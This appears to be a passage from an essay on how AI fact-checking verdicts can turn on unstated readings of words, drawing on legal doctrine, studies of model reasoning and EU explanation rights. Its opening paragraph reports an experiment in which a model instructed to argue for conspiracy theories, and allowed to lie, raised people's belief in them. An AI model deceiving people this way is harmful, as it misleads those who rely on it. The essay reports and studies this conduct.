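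Newer models can also persuade people of false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with a model that was told to argue either for or against it and was allowed to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower belief, and people rated it as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. A later correction reversed that effect. Most wrong verdicts come from mistakes rather than instructions to mislead, but the experiment shows that false arguments don't necessarily feel less convincing than true ones.

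### Why a hidden dispute over a word is hard to notice

None of these experiments separated explanations that had a fact wrong from those that took a word differently. There is reason to think that the second kind is harder for a reader to catch. Compare two rationales for rejecting the statement about the firm:

- "False. The 95 agency workers were there in 2023, so the firm employed 430 people at the end of 2024."
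- "False. The firm had 430 people on its payroll at the end of 2024, well short of 500."

A reader who looks up the passage will see that the first rationale has the wrong year. The same check makes the second rationale look better, because the passage does give 430 as the number of people on the payroll. But the second rationale also depends on an unstated premise, that only people on the payroll are employed. Because the premise is unstated, the reader has nothing to look up, and the source appears to refute the statement.

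Adding more quotations from the passage wouldn't help unless one mentioned the agency workers. Even then, a reader might assume the model had a good reason for leaving those workers out.

### Errors of law and errors of fact

Courts divide mistakes in a similar way. A court makes an error of fact if it is wrong about what happened, such as the year someone worked at a firm. It makes an error of law if it is wrong about what a legal rule means or requires, such as whether "employed" in a statute covers agency workers.

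US federal appeals courts decide questions of law afresh but must accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly erroneous. They defer on facts mainly because only the trial judge heard the witnesses. Appeal judges can read a statute as well as the trial judge can, and their reading also has to work for later cases.

Disputes about words don't always count as questions of law, however. In *Brutus v Cozens* (1972), a protester against apartheid had interrupted a tennis match at Wimbledon, and magistrates had to decide whether his behaviour was "insulting". They decided it wasn't. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let their decision stand and held that the meaning of an ordinary English word is not a question of law.

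A reviewer can read the same passage as the model, so the reason for deferring to a trial judge on the facts doesn't apply. The model's reading of words needs close review for the same reason that a judge's reading of the law does. A model that leaves agency workers out of "employed" may do so in every statement that contains the word, so a reviewer who finds one such mistake should look for others.

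*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja et al., 2025) used the legal distinction to classify models' mistakes. The models answered multiple-choice questions from a textbook on US civil procedure, with the relevant rules in the prompt. One question concerned Marla, who had moved from Montana to Denver for a two-year course and might stay there afterwards. A person's legal home, or domicile, is where they live and intend to remain indefinitely. Many models had the facts right but misread "indefinitely", choosing Montana because the course would last only two years. In this rule, the word means without a definite plan to leave, so Marla's domicile was in Colorado.

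Human annotators checked 537 steps of reasoning by four models:

| Type of mistake | Associated with | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Error of law | 115 |
| Irrelevant premise | Error of law | 8 |
| Factual hallucination | Error of fact | 8 |

The "misinterpretation" category, with 115 cases, covers misread words, but also leaving out part of the context, applying a rule incorrectly and making wrong assumptions about the situation. The prompt supplied the facts, so the models had less occasion to make any up. The models are also old, and the table is weak evidence of how common each of the two causes is in fact-checking.

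The study also shows that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a sound justification. Across all 175 questions, GPT-4o chose the right answer 73.7% of the time, but only 44.5% of its responses had both the right answer and no mistake in the reasoning. GPT-4o also judged the responses, and it may have been too strict. For example, it counted it as a mistake when one response called Marla's plans "somewhat ambiguous", although Mishra and colleagues also call them ambiguous. When GPT-4o judged GPT-4 Turbo's responses, the gap between right answers and fully correct responses was 31 percentage points, but when people checked 30 of those responses, the gap was 10 points.

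### Models as guides to ordinary meaning

When a contract or statute doesn't define a word, US judges often ask how ordinary speakers of English would understand it. Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT about the meaning of "landscaping" when considering whether a contractor's insurance covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He argued that models might help with such questions because they are trained on many kinds of writing. In a later case, about whether threatening people with a gun "physically restrained" them, he gave models a more modest role alongside dictionaries and other tools.

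Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this idea on 138 imaginary insurance disputes. Fifteen models had to decide whether a policy covered a loss, and the question for each dispute was worded in nine ways. One wording asked whether the customer was covered, another whether the customer was not covered, and another whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered. A model reached the same conclusion with all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

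Some wordings, such as "do you disagree" followed by a negative statement, confuse people too. Even without the four wordings that most often changed the answer, the models were consistent only 33% of the time. Three small models also gave the same answer to every dispute when asked the simplest question.

About 30 people had judged each dispute in an earlier study. GPT-4 came closest to their answers. With the best wording and a cut-off chosen using the human answers, it predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Purushothama and colleagues consider one error in six cases too many for a court. They also report a more favourable view from the legal scholar Eric Martínez, who found that GPT-4's answers matched the majority view of laypeople on 78% of questions in another set and argued that courts do no better.

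When a model's verdict differs from people's, the difference doesn't always show which word caused it. In one dispute, Belinda's insurance covered damage from a "flow of water from an internal source". She filled a bathtub with paint for her sculptures, and the tub cracked. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", while only 17% of people did. The prompt told GPT-4 to consider how people would understand "internal source", and a bathtub in the house seems to be one. People may have objected that paint isn't water. If so, GPT-4 could have understood "internal source" as they did and still reached the opposite verdict.

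Most of the 15 models had little training beyond learning from text and following instructions, so they are a poor guide to current models. According to Purushothama and colleagues, a follow-up study found that GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly consistent across wordings but didn't match people's judgments well. A court that wants to know what ordinary people mean would get much the same answer however it worded the question, but that answer may be wrong.

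*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) is more optimistic about models as interpreters. It examines contracts, where lawyers agree that the aim is to find the term the parties would have written, so the model's answer can be compared with a correct one. Deciding what a word means to the public is a different task, and a model that succeeds at filling gaps in contracts may still fail at it.

### What European law requires

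Two EU laws give people a right to some explanation of automated decisions about them. Suppose a lender requires applicants to have been "employed by the same business" for two years. Ana has worked at a bakery for two years, but she worked there through an agency for the first year. A program rejects her application because it doesn't count that year.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only in certain cases, such as when a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

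The EU's Court of Justice explained that phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The person must be able to understand the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

Such an explanation could reveal or conceal how the lender interprets "employment". "You would have qualified with two years of employment" suggests that the program has Ana's dates wrong. "You would have qualified if the bakery had employed you directly in the first year" shows her that the dispute is about agency work.

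Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must also be based on certain high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

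Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on the article should check the amended timetable.

Neither law mentions the difference between disputing a fact and reading a word differently. Ana could argue that the lender's reading of "employed by" is one of the main elements of its decision, or part of the logic involved. That interpretation seems reasonable, because unless she knows how the lender read the phrase, she can't tell whether to send proof of her dates or challenge the rule. But the laws wouldn't usually apply to a fact-check of a firm's headcount, which isn't a decision about a person.

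### Whether to state the reading with the verdict

A verdict can include the reading it depends on, such as "False, if 'employed' means on the payroll." A reader who counts agency workers as employed can then see that the model hasn't found a mistake in the firm's figures.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* gives reasons to think this matters more for models than for people. A model can apply the same reading to huge numbers of cases, and its users often treat the answer as final. By contrast, when a court or a medical body defines a term, there is usually a known author, a procedure and a way to object. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that a law had prohibited for depicting "sex acts". Parents couldn't learn from a list of rejected books what the model had counted as depicting a sex act.

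Some fact-checking organisations, including Full Fact in Britain, already publish verdicts of a sentence or more instead of a single label. A fact-checker in the study by Warren and colleagues preferred this because readers might remember the reason as well as the word "false". He also warned that a sentence gives the writer more room to influence readers with emotive language.

A fact-checker needs to mention a reading of a statement only if it is admissible and would change the verdict. This answers the first objection, that almost every word could have another meaning and a verdict listing them all would be too long to be useful. Most of those meanings don't affect the answer and can be left out.

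Conditional verdicts can also be evasive. A fact-checker who fears criticism might call everybody's claims "true in one sense." Allowing only readings with a written definition or established use prevents the worst of this. Hard cases remain, since a politician may rely on a definition that experts accept but most voters have never heard of. A fact-checker can call such a claim misleading, but then has to explain what listeners would probably take it to mean.

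The most serious objection is that people can choose the definition that gives the verdict they want, and stating that definition would make the verdict look more careful than it was. Purushothama and colleagues warn of a similar practice, "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords a question until the model gives the desired answer. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, discusses an older version of the problem, which is whether judges consult dictionaries to find out what a word means or cite them as "window-dressing" for a decision they already prefer.

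The fact-checker should fix the definition before seeing any verdict, as a tester does, and use the same one for similar statements, whoever made them. If agency workers count when a minister boasts about new jobs, they should also count when the opposition makes a similar boast.

On balance, it makes sense to give the verdict under the source's definition first, then any admissible reading that reverses it: "True, counting agency workers as the source does; false if only people on the payroll count." This is longer than "false", but it gives readers a direct answer and the information they need to dispute it. The wording should come from tests that change the definition, because a model's own account of how it interpreted a word may be wrong.

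### What to record

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) describes a system that records how it reached each verdict. Two models propose quotations for or against a claim, and a program checks that each quotation appears in the evidence. Another model judges what the quotation establishes without being told which side proposed it. The program then works out the verdict from the quotations that pass, or gives no verdict.

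In tests on 300 claims, the system gave no verdict on almost half, and 77% to 81% of the verdicts it gave were correct. A record like this makes a quotation easy to check, but the firm's "430 people on its payroll" would pass that check. If the model judging the quotation also left agency workers out of "employed", the system could still reject the statement. The record therefore also needs to include the definition of "employed".

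| Entry | For the invented firm |
|---|---|
| Statement and question | The exact sentence, and whether it is true given the passage |
| Evidence | The sentence with the figures 430 and 95, copied in full, and where to find it |
| Definition | "Employed" includes agency workers, according to the source; recorded before the first verdict |
| Verdict and reasoning | True: 430 + 95 = 525, which is more than 500 |
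| Other admissible readings | False if only people on the payroll count, because 430 is less than 500 |
| Missing or uncertain evidence | None that would change the total |
| Model's answers | "False" in 18 of 20 runs without the definition, and in 2 of 20 with it |
| Model and prompts | The model's name and version, the date, and every prompt in full |
| Responsibility | The person who approved the verdict, and how to challenge it |

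The record should let people challenge the facts and the definition separately. If someone shows that only 40 agency workers remained at the end of 2024, the editor has to correct the total and change the verdict to "false". If someone objects to counting agency workers at all, the person responsible for the definition should reply. If the definition changes, the editor has to recheck every verdict that used the old one.
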